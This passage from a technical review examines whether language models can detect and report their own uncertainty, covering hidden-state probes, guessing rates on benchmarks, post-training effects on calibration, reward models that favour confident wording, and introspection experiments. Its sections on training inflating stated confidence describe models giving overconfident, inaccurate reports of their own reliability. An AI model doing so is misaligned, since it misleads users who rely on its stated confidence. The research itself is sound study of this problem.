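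Tran trained a probe on the hidden states to predict whether the model's first answer was correct, then used it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. The probe's score rose both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it behaved more like a measure of commitment than of correctness. On questions left out of the training, this pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama 3 8B, but it did not hold for four other models. Tran didn't steer the models, so the study can't show whether this signal causes a model to keep its answer.

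### Detecting and correcting errors

A model can also act on doubt by revising its answer. Kumaran and colleagues put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and requested a second answer. Gemma judged 98% of its correct answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged wrong and 27% of those it had judged correct. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

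When Gemma was asked to check the answers, token probability did no better than chance at predicting which wrong ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74. A probe on the hidden state stored just after the answer reached at least 0.89. Because that state came before the request to check, much of the verdict was already present by then.

To test whether the probe was responding only to the text, the team trained a classifier on word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer. It predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.56 and added nothing to the other measures. The team also controlled for the model's knowledge, measured as the share of correct answers among 20 samples per question. The hidden state still improved predictions of which answers Gemma would change. These controls make the error-detection result stronger than most probe findings,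 although a word-frequency classifier can't measure how familiar a name is to the model.

The team also claims that the model has internal information about which errors it can fix, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence was close to chance. But the text classifier scored 0.59 when predicting whether second answers were correct, so the probe's advantage over surface features looks small. The probe did better when Gemma corrected wrong answers written by another model, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. The team replicated the main findings on Qwen 2.5 7B.

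### A default that familiar names switch off

In an ordinary chat, a model usually has to start its reply before it has an answer to evaluate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that can act at that point. When a user asks a question, features associated with being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people and things suppress them.

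One of their examples asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher:

1. The question activates the features for being unable to answer. Left alone, they would lead to a refusal.
2. Karpathy's name activates features that normally accompany things the model knows about.
3. These features suppress the default, and the model begins to answer.
4. The model now needs a title. It gives *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write.

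The mechanism fails when the model recognises the name but doesn't know the fact. By the time it has to produce a title, it has already started a sentence that needs one.

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders to identify directions in the hidden states that indicate whether the model recognises a named entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew. In both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the direction for unknown entities also reduced attention to the entity's name, while steering along the direction for known entities increased it. Steering may therefore cause some refusals by making it harder for the model to retrieve facts about the entity, not only by signalling that the entity is unknown.

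A check for familiar names would catch many fabrications about obscure people but miss errors about famous ones. Cheang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Llama to refuse. The check also happens before the model answers, so it can't use the evaluation that forms afterward, which was much more informative in Gemma 4. This may explain why a model can reject an answer it has just stated confidently when asked to check it.

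### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that measures how often models guess when they lack an answer. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its main score penalises wrong answers but not refusals, whereas many benchmarks reward guessing. The testing firm behind it, Artificial Analysis, also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In articles on new models in autumn 2026, the firm reported these rates:

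| Model | When reported | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | late October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | late October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | late October | 4% |

A capable model does not have to guess often, and the rate of guessing can change quickly between versions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that it fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A drop that large probably reflects a stronger tendency to decline more than a change in what the model knows.

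A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In one edition of the Artificial Analysis ranking, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, which means it declined nearly every question it didn't get right. The most accurate model in that edition, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

Nor does the rate measure how well a model detects its own doubt. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and its internal confidence has an AUROC of 0.75. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, two cutoffs on the same signal give these results:

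| Cutoff for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55 | 27 | 18 | 60% |
| High | 19 | 3 | 78 | 4% |

The two rates are close to those of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, even though the internal doubt is the same in both rows. The actual models may differ in what they know, how well they detect their own doubt, and how much doubt they tolerate before declining. Published accuracy figures help a little, but a model can score low because it doesn't know the answers or because it declines to give them. Testers could separate the two by requiring each model to answer the questions it had declined, as in phase 1 of the DeepMind experiment, and counting how many it gets right.

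## Training that rewards assertive answers

Two models with the same internal doubt can guess at very different rates, so something besides doubt must determine how readily a model commits to an answer. One explanation is that training taught the model an assertive style. The argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining gives the model informative probabilities, so a doubtful answer gets a middling probability.
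2. Post-training rewards text that sounds sure.
3. The model therefore speaks more confidently than its probabilities warrant.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives a philosophical version of this argument. DeVilling argues that human raters prefer polished, comprehensive answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so "truth carries no gradient" in the resulting reward. That conclusion is too strong, because raters also reject answers for being wrong, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences makes models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. DeVilling offers no experiments, so each step of the argument needs evidence from other work.

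### Why pretraining yields calibrated probabilities

Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the penalty that depends on this 70% averages −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Correcting this kind of miscalibration is therefore an easy improvement that training has probably already made. Kalai and colleagues prove a simple version of this result. They show that a certain measure of miscalibration equals the rate at which the penalty changes when all the high probabilities are scaled up or down together.

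The best-known evidence is two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 assigned to the letters A to D matched how often those letters were correct. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities matched much less closely.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to open-ended questions and newer models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each trivia or maths question and measured how often the answers agreed. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

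Their theory also predicts when this calibration should fail. To make the improvement described above, a model must predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. It usually can't do this for a maths problem it has to work through in writing. Base models that reasoned in writing were indeed underconfident on maths. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

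There is good evidence that pretraining produces calibrated probabilities, at least for direct answers. But a calibrated base model can still state a doubtful birthday without a hedge, because most texts that mention a birthday state it that way.

### Post-training changes the probabilities too

Post-training changes a model's probabilities as well as its wording, whereas the stylistic argument assumes that the probabilities stay informative. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, the average ECE of the probabilities for the four options rose from 0.06 to 0.22 after tuning. Of this 0.16 increase, 0.13 appeared even when they prompted the tuned models without the usual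 chat format, so the format explains only a small part of it.

This creates a problem for the third step of the argument. Suppose the base model gives 14 March a probability of 40% and post-training raises it to 85%. The flat statement "He was born on 14 March" now fits the model's probabilities better, although the model has learned nothing about the organist. Training has hidden some of the doubt by changing the probabilities, so comparing the tuned model's words with its own probabilities would miss the doubt hidden this way.

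However, the model may still rank doubtful answers below more certain ones. If the probability it gives a famous composer's birthday also rises, from 95% to 99%, the organist's date still ranks lower, and recalibration can recover the difference. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found this pattern in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning generally made token probability and agreement among sampled answers less well calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

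Tuning can also make agreement among sampled answers depend more on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat model's answers varied more across paraphrases. Sampling answers to only one wording may therefore miss uncertainty that several wordings would reveal.

It is less clear which stage of post-training makes models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained further on preferences between pairs of answers. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. Yet *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that imitating examples is enough to make open models overconfident on MMLU. Both results could be right, because imitation should produce calibrated probabilities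 only for text that resembles the training examples, and exam questions may not resemble them.

Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that, after fine-tuning, calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Developers usually turn human preferences into a training signal through a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers a rater would choose. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on answers to questions about capital cities, phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's…" scored 0.82, and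 hedged ones scored −1.86.

In the standard method, a gap of d between two reward model scores corresponds to a predicted probability of 1 / (1 + e^−d) that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer. By that formula, raters would choose a typical plain statement over a typical hedged one 99.7% of the time. Training language models on such a reward strongly favors answers without hedges.

The human ratings behind this reward model show a much weaker preference against hedging. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic wording was also slightly less common in the chosen answers (2.72%) than in the rejected ones (2.95%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model seems to have greatly amplified a small tendency in the ratings.

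Raters may have rejected some hedged answers for their mistakes rather than for hedging. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models from 2023 to express their certainty on exam questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. Hedged answers in the preference data may also have been worse on average, and the study of that data didn't control for correctness.

A preference for plain statements still amounts to a preference for confident ones, because readers treat the two alike. In another experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI system's answers and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain and emphatic answers about 90% of the time and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

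Reward models also give higher rewards to answers that state high confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) paired identical answers and attached a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to the answer with the higher score, even when raters had originally rejected that answer. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the models probably learned to favor confident wording and generalized this to numbers.

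Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high numbers on answers that raters chose and low numbers on those they rejected. The other changes the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. For an answer that scores one point below average, a stated confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.8, while a confidence of 0.2 raises it by 0.6.

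This formula discourages confidence in poor answers, but it doesn't reward accurate confidence estimates. A model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% when the expected score of its answer is above average and 0% when it is below, so a model that is 70% sure never does best by stating 70%. The formula also measures answer quality by the reward model's score, which can be high for a fluent falsehood.

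### Scores that make guessing the best choice

Kalai and colleagues give a different reason why post-training might produce confident errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a question asks for a date and the model gives 14 March a 40% chance of being right, answering "14 March" has an expected score of 0.4, while declining scores 0. Even a random guess among 365 dates has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

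A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, a model with a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the organist answer has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and the expected score is −5. In both cases the model should decline.

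Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that benchmarks state the threshold t in their instructions. This would make the best strategy clear, although GPT-4o followed such thresholds only loosely in the DeepMind and Princeton experiments.

Right-or-wrong scoring can affect whether a model answers, but it gives the model no reason to remove hedges from its answers. A grader who checks only the date would normally give full marks to "Probably 14 March, but I'm far from sure". A rater who dislikes hedges would mark that answer down even if the date were correct. Penalising wrong answers on benchmarks could therefore make models decline more often without making their remaining answers less assertive.

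The calculation is correct, but Kalai and colleagues offer no training experiment to measure how strongly benchmark scores shape training, so that remains an open question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly expect calibration to keep getting worse for as long as developers optimise accuracy without measuring calibration. Current models differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that developers can resist the incentive.

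### Stated confidence before and after tuning

According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' summary, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the confidence instruction-tuned models stated was better calibrated than the probabilities they gave their answers. This contradicts the simple claim that post-training mainly made these models state more confidence than their probabilities warranted, which should have left their stated confidence worse calibrated than their probabilities. A likely reason for the result is that post-training had inflated the probabilities even more than the words.

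Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence, both in words and as percentages. They attribute this to the tuned models being better at following instructions and producing the required format. Token probability was still the best calibrated measure overall on their multiple-choice questions, and stated percentages were the worst.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about tuning. Averaging their MMLU results over the six models gives these values for ECE:

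| Confidence measure | Base | Tuned, without chat format | Tuned, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal label | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The two studies asked models to rate different answers, which may explain the conflict. Terranova and colleagues measured confidence in the answer the model chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made each model rate all four options, three of which were wrong. If a model chooses correctly 70% of the time and tuning raises all its ratings from 50% to 80%, its ECE on chosen answers falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but its ECE over all four options rises from 0.25 to 0.55. A general rise in stated confidence could produce both results, so the improvement that Terranova and colleagues found doesn't prove that tuning made the models less confident.

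The results in the base column are harder to explain by style alone. Base models had well-calibrated probabilities, yet their stated percentages had an ECE of 0.39. Preference training can't have caused this gap, because base models haven't had any. The 30-model study also found only a weak link between stated confidence and token probability in base models. A base model may never have learned what number belongs after "Confidence:", since its training text seldom includes answers with honest confidence ratings.

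Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it is presented as their own. They put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, ratings for answers in the model's turn were higher by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for verbal labels. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

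A general habit of sounding sure would raise both ratings equally, so it can't explain this difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. They recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, a change that lowered the ECE in their tests. On MMLU, the lower ECE is weak evidence of better judgement, because three quarters of the rated options are wrong and almost any drop in confidence would reduce it. The ECE also fell on three sets of questions without listed options, but the study doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones any better.

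### Comparing checkpoints

Comparing successive checkpoints of the same model tests the stylistic explanation more directly. If that explanation is right, the model's language should become more assertive when preference training begins, and training with a different reward should lead the model to express its latent uncertainty.

As predicted, the models tested expressed more certainty after preference training. Zhou and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 to answer exam questions and express their certainty. The base version and the version trained on example answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained on human preferences did the reverse. Llama 2 also switched from hedges to emphasis between its base and chat versions. Leng and colleagues found that the confidence scores of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were more spread out before preference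 training and bunched near the top of the scale after it.

Leng and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned only from example answers. The first three columns below show their results averaged over six datasets, with the model answering directly. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

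| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 94% |
| Ordinary reward, no requests for confidence | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 95% |
| Ordinary reward, some requests for confidence | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.51 | almost 100% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 92% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 87% |

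The middle row is good evidence that reward can inflate stated confidence. The only difference from the row above is that some training prompts asked for a confidence score. Because the reward model favored high scores, training could then raise them directly. The trained model gave nearly every answer the top score, and its scores became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

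The model's stated confidence was already about 94% before any reinforcement learning, when it was right only half the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised that confidence by about one percentage point. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of Leng and colleagues' 12 comparisons for this model, which include tests with written reasoning, mostly because accuracy rose, although they describe ordinary reinforcement learning as harmful to calibration. The changes for Mistral-7B were mostly small. Preference training therefore can't be the main source of high confidence ratings in these models.

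Both modified rewards lowered the ECE without a meaningful gain in AUROC. They reduced the model's expressed confidence overall but didn't help it express less confidence in the answers that were more likely to be wrong. This is a limited test of whether a better reward could get the model to express its latent uncertainty, because neither one used correctness labels or rewarded the model for reporting its actual chance of being right.

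None of these experiments tracked both a model's wording and how often its sampled answers agree over a single training run. Researchers could ask each checkpoint for the organist's birthday many times, then record how often the dates agree and how certain each answer sounds. If the answers sound more certain while agreement stays at 40%, training has changed the style. If agreement rises towards 100% on a wrong date, training has also removed doubt that a more honest style could have expressed.

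## Whether models have access to their own uncertainty

A competing explanation to the stylistic one is that the model doesn't use its uncertainty at all when it reports its confidence, and only predicts what a speaker would say. Speakers who have just stated a date usually claim to be sure of it, so the model would be likely to report 95% confidence no matter how much its sampled answers vary.

A model without access to its own uncertainty could still give sensible confidence ratings by copying how people hedge about obscure subjects. To find out whether a rating reflects the model's own state, researchers have to compare it with what an outsider could have guessed.

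### What privileged access means

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that later studies have built on. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly when asked, and a stronger model does not, even with the first model's training data and the same question. "I am GPT-4o" fails this test because the name is probably in the training data. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" fails if training included many corrections of the model's sums, but might pass otherwise. A report of 40% confidence in the organist's birthday would pass only if an outsider who had read the same conversation and knew the model's general record could not have given the same figure.

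Researchers cannot in practice give one company's training data to another company's model, so they train the second model on many examples of the first model's behaviour. They then ask both models to predict how the first will behave on new questions. The first model predicts its own behaviour more accurately, which is the evidence for privileged access.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a clear lead would not show introspection in the strong sense, which requires a second-order process that monitors the first-order one. A model that classifies film reviews also reads its label off its hidden states, and this is not usually called introspection. A weaker condition is more useful for detecting hidden doubt, because someone deciding whether to trust "14 March" only needs the rating to carry information about this model's uncertainty, however the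 model produces it.

### Predicting one's own output

Binder and colleagues asked models about answers they had not yet given. A typical question quotes the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right reply is "u". The models could not reason in writing first. Before training they did about as well as a guesser who always gives the most common reply, so the team trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples. Accuracy on new kinds of tasks was:

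| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. When the team then trained GPT-4o to imitate another model's answers, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the training included no predictions about the new behaviour.

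The likely mechanism is what Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. Llama can run its own network on the quoted phrase and read off a letter, whereas GPT-4o has to predict the letter without running Llama's network. This would explain why the method failed for long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review the model would write. The method also failed on the question closest to confidence, whether the model would change its answer when challenged or given a hint. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

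Some models can predict their own answers without special training. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) gave models a question they had already answered, hid their earlier answer, told them that answer was wrong and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than after a neutral message that the answer had been lost, but even the best achieved only about half the possible increase. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an increase on both question sets that random choice, picking implausible options or added noise could not explain.

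A lead over a very different model is weak evidence, however, because GPT-4o may predict Llama badly just by being unlike it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with near-twins. Their 21 open models, of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, included copies of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers from which training started. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's preference directly:

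preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The team also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own preferences, its answers should match them better than they match the preferences of a very similar model. After the team controlled for how similar the two models were, no model's answers did. Within a single model, the correlation between answers and preferences never exceeded 0.25. The results were the same when the models chose between two possible next words, including in strings of random words where neither choice was right.

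This null result has two weaknesses. The prompts ask about English, so a model might not use its own probabilities to answer even if it had perfect access to them, though this is less of a problem for the random strings. The twins' preferences were also so similar that an advantage over a twin would have been hard to detect. Still, the test concerns the probabilities used to compute token probability, so it is more relevant to confidence than predicting a letter is.

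Song and colleagues later worked with Harvey Lederman to make the definition stricter. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a self-report must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A confidence rating would then have to be more reliable than, for example, a small classifier that reads only the question.

### Reporting hidden states

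Other experiments test whether models can report on their hidden states. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed neurofeedback from neuroscience, a method in which people see a live readout of their brain activity and try to change it. The team chose a direction in the hidden states of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and labeled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where its hidden state fell along that direction. The prompt listed sentences with their labels, and the model had to label a new one.

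Llama 3.1 8B improved with more examples. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral behaviour, the subject of the sentences, and worse when the direction had no obvious meaning or accounted for little of the variation. Its accuracy stayed well below that of an ideal observer of the hidden states. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. They also found that models could shift their hidden states towards a requested label, and that the effect was much stronger when the models wrote the sentence themselves than when the experimenters supplied it.

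Singh and colleagues showed that the labelling task doesn't require access to hidden states. If a sentence describes a theft, anyone can guess that it belongs with the immoral ones. They trained a simple classifier on the words' representations before any layer had processed them, and it matched the models' accuracy. When they changed the labels so that they could no longer be inferred from the sentence's meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to chance. A redesigned version of the task might still reveal some access, but the original results are what we would expect from models that understood the sentences without monitoring their own hidden states. The results on controlling hidden states are harder to explain away, but a model that can shift a state can't necessarily report it.

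### Detecting an injected concept

If an experimenter changes a model's hidden states but not the text, the model can't use the text to detect the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for a concept such as "bread", added it to the hidden states of Claude models, and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

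Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Injecting concepts did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often, which counts against a general bias towards agreement. But the ability depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept.

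Lindsey sets four requirements for introspective awareness. A model's report about its state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, the state's influence must not pass through text the model has already written, and the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. The experiments support the first three requirements in the successful trials, but Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the fourth.

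Singh and colleagues tested whether models were detecting injections into their hidden states or just noticing that something was odd. On some trials, they left the hidden states unchanged and put lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" in the prompt. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 48.5% of these trials and on 10.9% of the trials with an actual injection. Neither choice described a manipulated prompt, so the team added an option that did. Llama 3.1 70B then performed near chance with one wording of the instructions. With another wording, it identified 40% of the injections correctly and labeled 38% as prompt manipulations.

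In that second result, Llama may have had some information about the source, but far too little to support a reliable report. It labeled only 17% of the prompt manipulations as injections and 28% as prompt manipulations. Among the trials it gave either label, it chose "injection" for 38% of the manipulated prompts and 52% of the real injections.

Success on this kind of task may also be weak evidence of access in general. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the hidden states of one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. Early in pretraining, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model scored 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of the base model's training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The network contained the information long before the model could report it, and the no-access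 explanation proposes the same kind of gap for doubt. But the probe scored 37.2% even in an untrained network with random parameters. The alteration leaves such an obvious trace that a model could report it without any broad ability to inspect its internal states. The finished model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the team made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

In the concept-injection experiment, the added vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state. A model's uncertainty about a fact, such as an organist's birthday, arises during ordinary processing without any such disturbance. The successes and failures with injected concepts therefore don't directly show whether models have access to their own confidence.

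### Results about uncertainty itself

Ackerman's other experiment, the Delegate Game, tests whether models use their own uncertainty. A model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past results appear in the prompt, aiming to maximise the team's score. The model never states a confidence, so it can't succeed by imitating how people express confidence. It should delegate the questions it is unsure of. Ackerman measured that uncertainty beforehand as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the answer options.

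Most of the models with available token probabilities delegated more when their entropy was high, even after controlling for the topic, the length of the question and other signs of difficulty. The partial correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Across all 17 models, the partial correlation between delegating and having answered wrongly beforehand was at most 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the remaining variation. Signs of difficulty in the question often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Several models also misused these signs, delegating questions with numerical answers more often although they were better than average at them.

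Ackerman considered whether delegating might simply become the most likely output whenever probability is spread thinly across the answer options, without any assessment of confidence. Models still succeeded in a version where they only had to write "answer" or "delegate", so this isn't the whole explanation. However, the controls did not include other models' uncertainty about the same question. A model could learn to recognise questions that are hard for language models in general, which may differ from those that look hard to people, without any access to its own state.

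Binder and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to measuring access to uncertainty. For sequences of animals, they sampled each model's answer 20 times and compared the spread of those answers with the probabilities the model gave to its predictions. If a model would answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70%. The average error was 23.0 percentage points without training, 21.3 when another model made the predictions, and 8.7 when a model trained on its own behaviour did. That model had information about how much its own answers vary, which is what sampled agreement measures, but the information was in the probabilities of its prediction, and a reader would see only the predicted letter.

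The remaining evidence comes from confidence ratings. The DeepMind team's swaps show that Gemma 3 27B's rating depends causally on an internal state, which meets Lindsey's second requirement. However, that state may reflect little more than familiarity.

### Good calibration without access

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about birthdays, 50 about famous composers and 50 about obscure organists. Each model gets 45 of the composers and 10 of the organists right, but the organists they get right are different. Model A states 90% confidence for every composer and 20% for every organist. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.85, which would be excellent for stated confidence.

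If we score the same ratings against model B's answers, the ECE is still 0 and the AUROC is still 0.85. The ratings reflect properties of the questions, so they fit any similarly trained model. If model A had privileged access to its own uncertainty, it would rate the 10 organists it answers correctly about above the other 40, and its ratings would fit its own answers better than model B's.

This comparison is rare in research on confidence. Kadavath and colleagues made it with two models trained to predict their own accuracy and found only a small difference. Binder and colleagues describe that study's evidence as mixed but generally positive, and call for the same test on stronger models. The result doesn't show how much access a chat model has without such training.

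### Biased reports and uninformative reports

The stylistic explanation and the no-access explanation don't exclude each other, because they describe different faults. A report is biased if it is too high or too low on average. It is uninformative if it doesn't vary with the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. On 50 of them its intrinsic confidence is 80% and 40 are right, and on the other 50 it is 20% and 10 are right. These invented reports show how the usual scores respond to each fault:

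| Report | Stated on the surer half | Stated on the less sure half | Average minus accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Biased but informative | 95% | 85% | +40 points | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Unbiased but uninformative | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Biased and uninformative | 90% | 90% | +40 points | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Here ECE detects only the bias, and AUROC detects only the lack of information. Anyone with some labelled answers can fully correct the biased but informative report by converting 95% to 80% and 85% to 20%. No conversion can correct a report of 90% on everything, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

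If a model has access to its own uncertainty but sounds overconfident as a matter of style, its confidence ratings would be too high but would still fall as its uncertainty rose. Without that access, its ratings would not reflect its uncertainty, and their level would depend on the text it imitates. Since people tend to sound sure of the facts they state, those ratings would probably be too high as well. A high average rating is therefore not evidence for the stylistic explanation over a lack of access.

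AUROC also depends on how hard the questions are for the model. Psychologists studying human confidence face the same problem. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes their solution, a ratio called meta-d′/d′, which divides a person's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones by their ability at the task. This allows fairer comparisons between models of different strength, but it can't show whether a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones comes from privileged access or from the question.

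A strong enough bias can also make a report uninformative. If training pushes every rating to 100%, the AUROC falls to 0.5 even though the network may still have access to its uncertainty. Leng and colleagues' training with an ordinary reward had almost this effect on Llama 3 8B. To check whether the uncertainty is still accessible, one could look at the probabilities of the possible ratings as well as the rating the model writes. A model might write "100" after two answers but give that number a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.70 for the other.

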